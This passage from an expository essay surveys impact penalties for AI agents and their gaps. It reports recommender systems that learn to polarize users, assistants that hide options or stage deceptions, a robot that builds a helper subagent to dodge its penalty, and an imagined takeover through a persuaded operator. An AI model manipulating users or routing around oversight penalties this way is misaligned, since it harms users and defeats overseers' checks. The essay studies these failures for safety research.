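The choice of auxiliary rewards matters again when the agent uses its new control. If the agent commits to the prosecutor's favorite test for all 100 cases, it can still attain 60 convictions, so a reward for convictions registers no change. A reward for acquittals does register a change, because the number of acquittals the agent can attain falls from 100 to 40.

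### User tampering in recommender systems

Recommender systems are a more favorable case for the penalty, because much of their data is people's reactions. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies systems that may learn to change users' opinions to get more clicks.

In the model, the system's state is a record of past recommendations and clicks, while the user's interests and opinions are hidden. Two students, Alice and Bob, might click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The system has the same record for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

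Recommendations can also change users' hidden opinions, which affect later clicks and so the system's reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call *user tampering* learnable if the system can increase its expected reward this way. A system *exploits* it if, in some state, its learned policy makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' preferences.

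Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with simulated users and a Q-learning system that made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each user had a probability of clicking on articles from each source. Showing partisan users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies of polarization on social media, but greatly simplified it.

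In roughly the first quarter of its recommendations, the system showed left-leaning users centrist and left-wing articles, apparently to find out what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it collected clicks on left-wing articles from these users, who were now further to the left. It did the reverse with right-leaning users, and matched the preferences of the centrist user, whom it had no way to polarize. It used the same strategy with four users who were not in the training set.

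The simulation's "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a right-wing one. If seeing eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the chance for left-wing articles to 0.75, showing those eight and then 15 left-wing articles would produce about 12 clicks. Showing 23 left-wing articles from the start would produce about 9.

However, a much simpler policy earned a similar reward in the simulation. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It is worrying that repeated training runs kept producing the manipulative policy even though it offered little advantage. But the small advantage is also encouraging, because it means that preventing manipulation might not reduce reward much.

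Suppose designers added an attainable-utility penalty with an auxiliary reward for clicks on left-wing articles. Polarizing a left-leaning user makes more of those clicks attainable, so the penalty can register a change in opinions that the system never observes. But the penalty would be small, because it compares acting with waiting for only one step. If waiting uses up one of the 30 turns, the system could still start polarizing the user on the next turn and would lose at most 0.75 of a click. Skipping an ordinary recommendation could reduce clicks by just as much. The penalty would also leave out any effects of the user's new opinions outside the app, such as on how they vote or treat their neighbours.

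Kasirzadeh and Evans also consider remedies designed for agents that tamper with their own reward function, and find that most don't apply to recommenders. In a recommender's case, the reward function stays the same and the user changes. Most of the remedies also require that the hidden quantity not influence the next state. A recommender can't meet this condition, because it learns from clicks, and clicks depend on the user's opinions.

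### When withholding information helps

The prosecutor and the recommender both have goals that differ from those of the people they influence. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever restrict what that person sees. In the paper's model, the human and the assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward is, and each sees only part of the world.

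An action *interferes with observations* if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but give the human strictly more information. One signal is strictly more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the true state could produce the second by garbling the first, but couldn't produce the first by garbling the second.

Sometimes the best assistant has no reason to interfere with what the human sees. Suppose an assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine with logging switched off. The installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human shouldn't run it. If the assistant first turns logging back on, the human can skip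 the experiment when the installation fails, which raises the average to 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its failures.

In another example, the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with the machine's other software, and it can communicate this only by hiding items from the list, so the best it can do is hide the incompatible versions. This counts as interference, but it leaves the human better off.

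Emmons and colleagues prove that if the human also plays optimally, an assistant never needs to interfere when it has no private information or when it can send the human unlimited messages without using time or other resources. They still expect interference to matter in practice, because reading messages takes time and people may misunderstand them.

Whether hiding the incompatible versions removes information also depends on what the human knows. Someone who knows the assistant's rule can tell from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which the full list doesn't show. If interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy instead of single actions, there is always an optimal solution without interference. The paper avoids the word "deception" because a human who knows the policy can form accurate probabilities even when the assistant interferes, though most users of real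 assistants don't know the policy.

An assistant may also interfere with what a user sees to learn what the user wants. In one example, it must find out whether a user prefers computers built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, but only ordinary ones are available. It makes one of them look like a graphics machine and watches which one the user picks. The user would probably object to this more than to the shortened list. The assistant doesn't need to do this if the user can simply tell it their preference.

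Finally, withholding information can help people who make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary only identifies the better setting, which is worth 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose each option with probability proportional to e^(βv), where v is the option's expected value and a higher β means fewer mistakes.

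With β = 1, a user who reads the summary chooses correctly 98% of the time and gets 3.93 on average. A user who reads the manual chooses correctly 73% of the time when the better setting is worth 1, and almost always when it is worth 7, for an average of 3.86. The summary is slightly better because it prevents mistakes in cases where the manual would reveal that little is at stake. This result depends on the model of human error, which the paper didn't test on people.

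Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products in 30,000 trials. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers. The human could see one of them, and the assistant could see the other for some products. The assistant could hide products from the human. When it had no private information, each additional hidden product made the outcome worse. The best number of products to hide rose as the assistant had more private information. When it had private information about two products and the human chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four of the five, which meant making the choice itself.

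Giving the human more information can also weaken oversight. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes a result by Garber and colleagues about an assistant that can act immediately or wait for a human who may switch it off. The assistant can become less willing to wait when the human has more information. *Core Safety Values* proposes ranking waiting for the human above every other objective.

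An attainable-utility penalty wouldn't distinguish helpful from harmful interference. Suppose four CUDA versions are available, only one works, and the human picks at random from the versions listed. The assistant can edit the list once, and its only auxiliary reward is for software that works. Hiding the three bad versions raises the chance of success from 25% to 100%, a change of 0.75. Hiding the good one lowers it from 25% to 0%, a change of only 0.25, so the penalty is three times as large for the helpful edit.

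Emmons and colleagues suggest that AI systems could tell users when they withhold something and let them override that decision. In the CUDA example, an assistant that also explained its rule would lose nothing, because the user could then read the shortened list as a list of compatible versions.

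## Influence through trust, authority and institutions

An assistant that decides which software versions a user sees also partly decides what the user installs. If it drew up a city council's agenda, it could influence the council's decisions in the same way. *Leverage* is the ability to get other people or institutions to act, whether or not an agent uses it. Control of an agenda is one source of leverage. Trust is another, because people may follow the advice of an agent they trust. An organization may also give an agent formal authority, so that employees have to carry out its decisions, or permissions, so that a bank's computers accept its payment orders. Others may also come to depend on the agent. A firm whose staff have forgotten how to run the payroll will struggle to refuse the agent that runs it.

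An agent can usually look up its permissions and formal authority because somebody has recorded them. It cannot directly observe how much people trust it or depend on it, and often the only way to find out is to ask for something and see whether people do it.

### Power without visible conflict

The sociologist Steven Lukes distinguishes three dimensions of power. The first is the ability to win open conflicts. The political scientist Robert Dahl studied this ability in New Haven by checking whose preferences prevailed in actual decisions, and concluded that the city had no ruling elite, because different groups won on different issues.

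The second dimension is control of the agenda. As *Lukes on power* (2010) recounts, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that people have power if they create barriers, even unconsciously, to airing a conflict in public. The third dimension is influence over what people want or believe, which can leave them with no grievance to air.

Suppose the council's assistant writes a briefing that persuades councillors to approve a new road. An observer can compare the vote with what residents asked for. If the assistant instead leaves a complaint about the road off the agenda, there is no vote to examine, but the observer may still find the complaint. If residents get all their news from the assistant and never learn that the road could have gone elsewhere, nobody complains, and the observer has no event to investigate.

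Silence doesn't prove that the assistant has this kind of power, since the residents may simply like the road. They may also disagree with the council without saying so publicly. The political scientist James Scott found that people under domination often dissent in private while appearing to consent. An investigator could look for private dissent, but would find it only if people had formed a grievance.

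### How unused leverage can register

A penalty based on attainable utility measures what the agent *could* do, so it doesn't depend on a visible event. This is the best argument for using it against leverage. Lukes also treats power as a capacity, which someone can have without exercising.

Suppose a company offers its purchasing assistant the right to approve purchase requests. The offer expires today, and ten requests will arrive next month. The assistant doesn't discount later rewards. If it declines, a manager will approve six of the requests, whatever the assistant does. If it accepts, it can approve any number from none to ten. One request the manager would reject is for a faster server, which would let the assistant finish 30 reports instead of 20.

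| Auxiliary reward counts | Attainable after declining | Attainable after accepting | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved requests | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Rejected requests | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Reports finished | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Typing errors corrected in old files | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The first three rewards register the new right before the assistant has made any decisions to log. Although the third reward doesn't include approvals, it gives the largest penalty because approvals are useful for finishing reports. Using the right afterwards carries a much smaller penalty, because approving one request reduces the attainable number of rejections from 10 to 9 and leaves the attainable number of approvals at 10.

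So an auxiliary goal has to be one that other people's help would advance. Correcting typing errors is not such a goal, because gaining authority wouldn't make the assistant any better at it.

The value estimate also has to reflect that help is available. If designers froze the value networks after training, as in SafeLife, but before the assistant had approval rights, the networks would not have been trained on what approvals can achieve. Trust is even harder to account for, because an assistant that has never asked its colleagues for a favor has no data on whether they would agree.

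The penalty would nearly vanish if the offer stayed open, just as it shrank in the door-light example when the agent could send its message later. If the manager assigned the right without asking, the assistant would have it whether it acted or waited, so none of its actions would be penalized for gaining it. Organizations often assign authority without asking, so this is probably a serious gap.

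An impact penalty can also miss trust that is too narrow. In an online discussion of the method, a commenter imagined an agent that persuades its operator to run one particular program, which then takes over the world for the agent's main goal. The persuasion wouldn't make the operator any more willing to run a different program, so it wouldn't help with other goals. Turner replied that taking over the world would at least make the agent's existence more secure, which helps with almost any goal. The commenter answered that the program could make other goals harder to achieve, by just enough to cancel this advantage.

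### The subagent problem

Stuart Armstrong developed this kind of objection in a series of posts in 2020. In the first, *Appendix*, a robot's task is to press a blue button at the end of a long corridor. Glowing squares along the corridor give any robot the power to teleport. The auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1, the auxiliary reward is worth 0.73 if the robot is two moves from a glowing square and 0.81 if it is one move away. A heavy enough penalty therefore makes the robot zigzag down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest glowing square.

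The robot can avoid the penalty by building a helper from parts lying nearby. It stays two moves from a glowing square while building, so its own attainable utility never changes. It then does nothing forever, which carries no penalty, while the helper walks to a glowing square, learns to teleport and presses the blue button. If the robot itself has to be on the button, the helper can carry it there.

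The two robots have the same goal, but the penalty applies to only one of them. Attainable utility is calculated from what would happen if the *robot* switched to pursuing the red button, not if the helper did. Unlike the helper in Armstrong's 2018 proof, this one doesn't need to fake any observations, and the failure would occur even if the robot could see the whole world.

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* adds the condition that the robot must give up some control. If the robot could shout "go to the red button" and the helper would obey, the robot's own attainable utility would rise as the helper gained power, and the penalty would register the change. Influence that the agent can redirect towards other goals therefore counts towards the penalty, but influence through a helper with a fixed purpose may not.

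The same reasoning applies if the helper is a person or an institution. An assistant might persuade a donor to set up a foundation whose charter commits it to one policy. The assistant can't redirect the foundation's money, so its ability to achieve other goals may hardly change, even though the assistant has had a lasting influence on politics.

Inaction rollouts constrain the helper somewhat. Armstrong first supposes that the rollout follows some policy other than doing nothing. The helper can then preserve the robot's auxiliary value whenever the robot follows that policy, and act freely as soon as it doesn't. This fails if the rollout consists of doing nothing, because the robot is doing nothing in reality too and the helper can't tell the two situations apart. The helper must then keep the robot's attainable utility near the baseline permanently, but it can still become powerful in ways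 that don't affect that utility.

Armstrong finds that helpers mostly undermine limits on gaining ability, while limits on losing it hold up better. If the robot gives its only pair of legs to a helper that won't take orders, the robot can no longer reach the red button, and the penalty registers the loss. He concludes that the problem weakens attainable-utility penalties more than relative reachability, which aims to preserve the agent's access to many states.

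One reader objected that the definition seemed circular, because the helper's behavior depends on whether the robot is pursuing the auxiliary goal, while the best way to pursue that goal depends on the helper. Armstrong replied that the helper only needs a simple rule, such as getting out of the way if the robot starts moving. Another reader doubted that a helper committed to balancing out the robot's auxiliary values would be free to do much. Armstrong accepts that a long list of auxiliary rewards would impose many constraints, but he notes that a capable agent has many ways to satisfy them, and that the helper only has to make the penalty smaller than it would otherwise be.

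It is also unclear how designers could include the helper's abilities in the penalty, since they would first have to identify what counts as a helper. Armstrong compares a robot programmed to walk past the red button with a boulder rolling past it. Neither can turn towards the button, so it makes little sense to ask what either could achieve if it tried. A commenter made a similar point with a couple whose son breaks a vase. Whether the parents are responsible depends on his age and much else, so the commenter expected a robust measure to need detailed knowledge of its environment. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a red herring and arguing that simple measures had already worked in complex environments. That reply isn't very convincing here, since SafeLife 1.0 has only single-agent tasks. Turner did call the gap between an agent's measured and actual power the main open challenge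 for impact measurement.

### Measuring social influence from outside the agent

Researchers can also label influence directly instead of inferring it from an agent's options. Pan and colleagues did this in 2023 with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games containing more than 572,000 scenarios. At each step, the agent reads part of a story and chooses what its character does next. The researchers labeled these choices for game points, harm to other characters, 13 kinds of ethical violation, and power.

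Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, restate the power measure for an agent's policy π as

Power(π) = (1/k) · Σᵢ (E_watts + E_money + E_wellbeing + E_influence)

The sum covers k playthroughs, and each E adds up the labels of one type over a playthrough. Watts stand for physical energy, money for economic power, well-being for influence on how well other characters do, and the last term for effects on anyone's social status. Researchers then rescale the scores so that an agent choosing at random gets 100. Adding the four terms is somewhat arbitrary, because the total depends on how the labels scale energy against money or status.

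According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), Pan and colleagues had AI agents play a set of games and found that reinforcement-learning agents trained without ethical restrictions achieved the most goals and behaved unethically most often. GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off between its goals and ethical behavior. Mujtaba and colleagues later ran similar agents on ten of the games, replacing GPT-4 with LLaMA 2 7B, a small open model, and adding their own method for steering a trained agent as it plays.

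| Agent | Share of possible points | Social influence | All power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 30% | 167 | 164 |
| Trained with an "artificial conscience" | 28% | 102 | 106 |
| LLaMA 2, with an ethical prompt | 12% | 84 | 99 |
| Trained for points, then half steered | 16% | 87 | 96 |

Pan and colleagues' *artificial conscience* is a language model that predicts whether an action is harmful or power-seeking. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the agent's value for that action falls. This reduced social influence almost to a random agent's level while lowering game reward by about two percentage points. That is a better trade-off than the half-steered agent's, which lost nearly half its points. The steered agent's social-influence score comes from steering against that attribute alone, while its other two scores are averages over runs that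 each targeted a different attribute.

These results suggest that an agent can give up a lot of influence without becoming useless, at least in stories where a human author wrote every option. But less power-seeking tended to go with more deception and spying. Mujtaba and colleagues think this is because the games often offer a lie as the milder alternative to violence. The labels also describe only what is in the story, so they cannot record a change in a character's reputation that the text never mentions.

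*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how people are disempowered in real conversations with language models, and distinguishes this from deference. Following a system's advice isn't necessarily a problem, so counting how often people do so would be a poor measure of harmful leverage.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a formal index for a person who receives advice from an AI. The index is what the person could have attained with no adviser minus what they can expect to attain given how the interaction actually goes, with both values measured by the goals the person started with. A person who could have attained 10 alone and can now expect 7 has an index of 3. In the model, the adviser's influence can grow with the relationship, and under one of the model's assumptions, this growth reduces what people can secure for themselves even if their goals stay the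 same. The paper leaves changes in the goals themselves to future work, so it doesn't model Lukes's third dimension of power.

### Gradual disempowerment

Influence can also shift towards AI without any one system acquiring much of it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this *gradual disempowerment* and argue that even incremental improvements in AI could undermine people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. Institutions serve people partly because they need people to work in them. If AI takes over that work, institutions lose a reason to look after people, and voting and consumer choice may give people less control over them.

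Humans can lose influence this way without anyone intending it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that in this account humans may keep their nominal authority while ordinary competition removes their effective influence, with no single misaligned act. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams could win by working more cheaply, even if their work reflects human values less well.

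In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios treat technology as the main actor and leave out conflict. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that slows it down. Jedlička expects people to interpret events, organize and resist, perhaps before the most advanced systems arrive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that the scenario is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also asks why people couldn't respond to problems as they emerge, and argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

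Resistance seems likely if people lose their jobs and know why, but less likely if AI also shapes what they want and which alternatives they know about. Even AI that faithfully represents each person might not be enough. In a discussion under *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a co-author of the original paper gave the example of local governments in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might make more sophisticated threats. The co-author was unsure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

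### Many small actions

An attainable-utility penalty can add up small gains by a single agent. If 100 favors each raise an auxiliary value by 1 compared with waiting, the total penalty is 100, before discounting. But each gain may be smaller than the value network's errors.

Gains spread across many agents are a harder problem, and better measurement doesn't solve it. Suppose a city has 1,000 permit officers and needs at least 200 experienced ones to be able to take the work back from AI. Over several years, 900 separately run assistants each replace one officer, which leaves 100. If any one assistant had declined, 101 officers would have remained, and the city still couldn't have taken the work back. So a penalty that compared final outcomes would be zero for every assistant, even if it directly measured the city's ability to take the work back. The assistant that reduced the number below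 200 only made the loss happen slightly sooner, because the next replacement would have had the same effect.

Designers could compare the actual outcome with one in which every assistant from the same company did nothing. This comparison would register the loss if one company ran all 900 assistants. But if eighteen companies ran 50 each, removing any one company's assistants would leave only 150 officers, and the penalty would again be zero for all of them.

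*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as the work of many agents, with no single defining event. It expects that societies would have to manage much of the risk downstream, through how they adopt AI and whether they meet the needs of people it displaces. For military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests tracking human control over time to detect disempowerment before its worst effects, but says researchers still need a formal framework that defines what to track.

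## Auxiliary goals defined on an inferred world state

An agent that slanders a coworker may be almost certain that it has damaged her reputation, even if her reputation never affects anything the agent observes. An impact penalty misses this damage if designers compute its auxiliary rewards from observations. They could instead compute the rewards from the agent's best estimate of the hidden state, as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* does, so that effects the agent only infers can count. This works in theory, but in practice the agent's model must contain the right hidden variables and designers must be able to read them.

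### From a history to a penalty

*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) writes an agent's belief about the hidden state, or *belief state*, as

b_t = p(s_t | h_t)

where h_t is the history up to step t. If R(s) is the reward designers would assign to state s, the auxiliary reward at step t is the average of R over the belief state:

r_t = Σ_s b_t(s) · R(s)

As in any attainable-utility penalty, the designers then compare how much of this reward the agent could attain after acting with how much it could attain after waiting. Exact belief states are usually impractical, so real systems compress the history into a learned approximation, such as the internal state of a recurrent network.

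In the door-light example, slandering a coworker carried no penalty because it didn't affect the light. Suppose designers add an auxiliary reward of 1 for every step on which the colleague thinks well of the coworker. The agent can't observe the colleague's opinion, but it estimates an 80% probability that the opinion is good if it stays silent and 30% if it sends the slander. With a discount factor of 0.9, the attainable totals are 8 and 3, so the penalty is 5 before it is multiplied by λ.

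The table also includes the opposite reward and the cases where the agent could send the slander a step later or fully undo it a step later.

| Auxiliary reward | One chance to send, no retraction | Could also send it next step | Could retract it next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light is on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colleague thinks well of the coworker | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Colleague thinks badly of the coworker | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

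If the agent can do both, the penalty is 0.5 for either reward about the coworker, even if the agent never retracts anything. So a better basis doesn't fix the weakness of comparing actions one step at a time.

Defining auxiliary goals on an inferred world state helps against observational wireheading. An agent that switches off its camera still estimates an 80% chance that the colleague thinks well of the coworker. The estimate would also stay at 80% if the agent showed itself fake footage of the colleague praising her, provided its model represents the footage as fake.

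### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

Bill Hibbard proposed this kind of goal in response to a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in which an agent can use a *delusion box* to rewrite its own observations. Ring and Orseau argued that several kinds of agent with goals defined on observations would use the box. Hibbard noted that people often judge the state of things they aren't observing. His dogs were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and cared whether they were happy.

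Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent first learn the most probable model q of its environment, and then calculate utility from the model's hidden states:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible sequence of hidden states, so this is again an average over what the agent thinks may be true.

Hibbard's main example has three on-off variables. The agent sees two of them and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third, which always equals the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier. An agent that keeps watching can guess perfectly. The agent could use the delusion box to overwrite what it sees, but it leaves the box alone because the environment departs from its usual pattern on 1% of steps, so a blinded agent's guesses would gradually get worse. He presents two such examples but no general proof.

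The agent in this example keeps watching because it needs the information to make its guesses. A reward for the colleague's good opinion involves no guess, so it gives the agent no direct reason to watch or to deceive itself. This removes the temptation of the box, but an agent that doesn't watch will know about fewer of its own side effects.

Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's variables directly. Hibbard suggests giving the agent specifications, such as text descriptions or pictures, to match against whatever it learns. One of his examples assigns a utility of 1 when a person named John Smith is healthy, and he lists business reputation among the things designers could specify. If the agent finds no match, it fails or keeps looking. Hibbard's later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that errors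 in the model become errors in the utility function.

A badly chosen goal about the world's state can also reward self-deception, because that state includes the agent's own sensors and reward channel. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a utility function that is highest when the agent has fixed its reward signal at 1.

### Tracking billions of variables

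Designers who can't tell which variables matter could try to track a huge number of them. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) suggest tracking millions or even billions, as varied as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hope that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of these.

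The comparison is with a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To make that world possible, the switch-on signal could pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. If V is the list of all the variables' values, one version of the penalty is

R = max over v of |P(V = v | AI on) − P(V = v | AI off)|

The AI estimates these probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the variables. The definitions can also be rough. "The Shanghai closing numbers" could mean the signal on a certain wire, whatever that wire carries in worlds without a stock exchange. But designers have to leave out variables that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as its electricity consumption.

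Taken literally, the formula has a serious flaw. Suppose there are 100 independent on-off variables, and the AI raises the probability that each one is on from 50% to 60%. Any particular combination of 100 values is so improbable that R is less than 10⁻²², even though the AI has changed the probability for every variable. Comparing the variables one at a time would show a change of 0.1 in each. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could work, and this flaw seems fixable.

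The proposal is meant to detect an AI that is about to take over, so it is a poor fit for smaller harms. Slander at one company won't noticeably change the air pressure in Dhaka, and would register only if the list of variables included something like whether each employee still has her job next year. The proposal also lacks an advantage of attainable utility, because it compares what is likely to happen rather than what the AI could do. A purchasing assistant that gains the right to approve requests, but isn't expected to use it, changes none of the variables.

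A useful AI has to be allowed some impact, but the proposal has difficulty handling influence through messages. Even the news that the AI had done something might affect economic policy, so Armstrong and Levinstein consider exempting the content of its output from the penalty. They acknowledge that the message itself could then be very dangerous; an agent that works by email, for example, could slander anyone.

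A narrower exemption covers only a result that people announce later. For example, the AI might recommend one of a thousand stocks, and people would announce that the advice was good if that stock beat all the others. The AI must then keep the world close to one in which a random pick happened to win, so slander hidden in its advice could still count as impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider measuring impact by how much information about the future somebody would need to work out whether the AI had been on. They compare a low-impact AI to a 19th-century Londoner who left no trace in any record. But such a person could have made their neighbours miserable, and a measure based on surviving traces would mostly miss that. The harms that are hardest for an agent to observe may often leave the fewest records.

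### Side effects in a planner's vocabulary

Planning programs describe the world using *fluents*, statements that can change between true and false, such as "the vase is broken". People used to write a planner's model and its goal together, and mostly included only the fluents that mattered for the goal. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) discusses what changes when a planner learns its model from data. People who set goals for it may not know all of its fluents, or may misunderstand them, and so fail to rule out harmful plans. But a large set of learned fluents may also include some that describe side effects nobody thought of.

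In one example from Klassen and his coauthors, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal covers only the factory. Because the model has a fluent for oil on each square, a planner can detect the problem and clean up a few squares. But the researchers built this model by hand, so the example doesn't show that a learned model would have a fluent for oil.

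The simplest way to use a large vocabulary is to find the plan that changes the fewest fluents, but this could work badly for beliefs. If a robot has thrown out its owner's cake, telling the owner changes an extra fluent, "the owner believes there is cake in the fridge". A planner that minimizes changes would therefore keep quiet, as would a robot rewarded for keeping its owner's beliefs stable.

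A vocabulary that a planner learns from images may also be good enough to state people's goals but too limited to describe side effects. The planner could ask users which features it may change, but only about features already in its model. Klassen and colleagues mention another method, in which the planner offers several different plans and the user picks one. This takes more effort from the user, but might let them avoid a side effect that the model can't represent.

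### Who chooses the variables

Turner based his auxiliary goals on observations partly so that designers wouldn't have to choose an ontology. All three proposals bring back some of that choice, whether through Hibbard's specifications, Armstrong and Levinstein's list or the planner's fluents.

One reply is that observation-based goals also depend on the choices of whoever selected the sensors and trained the encoder. Another is that designers could leave the choice to chance by drawing random rewards over the agent's whole inferred state, much as Turner and colleagues did with gridworld states.

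Random rewards would register the slander very weakly. Suppose the agent tracks 1,000 hidden variables, and each auxiliary reward multiplies them by random weights between 0 and 1 and takes the average. If the slander's only effect is to lower the attainable total for one variable by 5, the average penalty is 0.5 × 5 / 1,000, or 0.0025, compared with 5 for a reward about the coworker alone. An action that lowers 200 trivial variables by the same amount would receive 200 times the penalty for the slander. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies both penalties by the same factor. Designers who want reputations to count for more have to specify which variables represent them.

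### The pointers problem

Identifying a reputation in an AI's model may be much harder than it sounds. John Wentworth's forum post *The Pointers Problem* observes that people mostly care about things they infer, such as whether other people are happy, rather than their raw sense data. They also want these things to be true, not merely to look true. But the inferred things are variables in people's own models of the world, and they may not match anything in an AI's model or in reality, as when someone cares about the happiness of ghosts.

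An AI that uses a person's model of the world inherits that model's errors. If the AI uses a better model, the things the person cares about may not be defined in it. Learning from people's judgments doesn't necessarily fix this. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world low if its mass graves are in the news, but they don't notice unreported graves, so the AI learns that people prefer mass killings to go unreported.

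A person's behaviour reveals even less. It can't show how much they value the happiness of people whom their choices never affect.

Some concepts are easier to match. Wentworth points out that trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, which even an alien would find useful for making predictions. Reputation is probably somewhere between trees and ghosts. It describes something real, but an AI might represent it as hundreds of separate facts about who would hire, promote or listen to the coworker.

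An impact penalty may also work without a full account of human values. It only has to detect a change in something closely tied to a reputation, not measure how much the reputation matters. A rough proxy could therefore be enough to register accidental damage. It would be less reliable with an agent that looks for ways around the penalty, because such an agent could damage the reputation without changing the proxy.

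### What a capable agent has to know

Specifying a variable perfectly doesn't help if the agent's model doesn't contain it, and a model trained to predict observations doesn't need to include variables that never affect them. Several recent theorems concern what an agent must know to be competent.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence. Suppose its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can watch how it responds to different goals can then estimate the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

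√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method has the agent bet on whether an action will produce a given result at most k times out of many attempts, or more often. The value of k at which the agent switches sides gives an estimate of the result's probability. If the true probability is one half and the agent does at least half as well as possible on goals with up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate is off by at most 0.1.

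In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model, and it improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Agents that pursue only immediate results, however, can be optimal without any such model.

The theorem's assumptions exclude most of the effects that impact penalties are supposed to catch. It assumes that the agent observes the full state, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover a world in which a broken vase stays broken.

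*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe the full state, provided their goals are about the true state. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In the proof, the agent can achieve its goals by acting at random for as long as it takes, so it needs its knowledge only to choose which side to bet on in its first move. The result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

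Cifuentes notes that an agent whose goals are about observations can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. So agents may learn about hidden variables if designers train them on goals about those variables, but then someone has to check whether the agents achieved those goals. For goals about reputations, that could mean surveying people after every training episode.

Nayebi (2026) proves in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that to perform well, an agent must remember differences that affect the predictions it is tested on. Suppose one history makes a colleague 90% likely to turn on a light, and another makes it 10% likely. An agent whose memory can't tell the two histories apart has to bet the same way in both. If the histories are equally common, the agent falls about 44% short of the best achievable success rate on average. But if no test depends on what the colleague thinks of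 a coworker, the theorem doesn't require the agent to remember that it slandered the coworker to the colleague.

The tests can also come from outside the agent's current job. A language model could have learned about reputations before it ever sent an email, by learning to predict novels and news stories in which a lost reputation changes what happens next.

### Beliefs decoded from language models

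Researchers have looked for such variables with *false-belief tasks*. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes these as tasks in which participants must predict what a character will do based on a mistaken belief that the participants don't share.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 study that gave false-belief stories to two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. The results suggest that the models represented the character's belief separately from what the reader knew. Pushing the activations in the directions the probes had found also changed the models' performance on belief tasks, including tasks the probes hadn't been trained on. This causal test is better evidence than decoding alone because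 it suggests that the models use the information.

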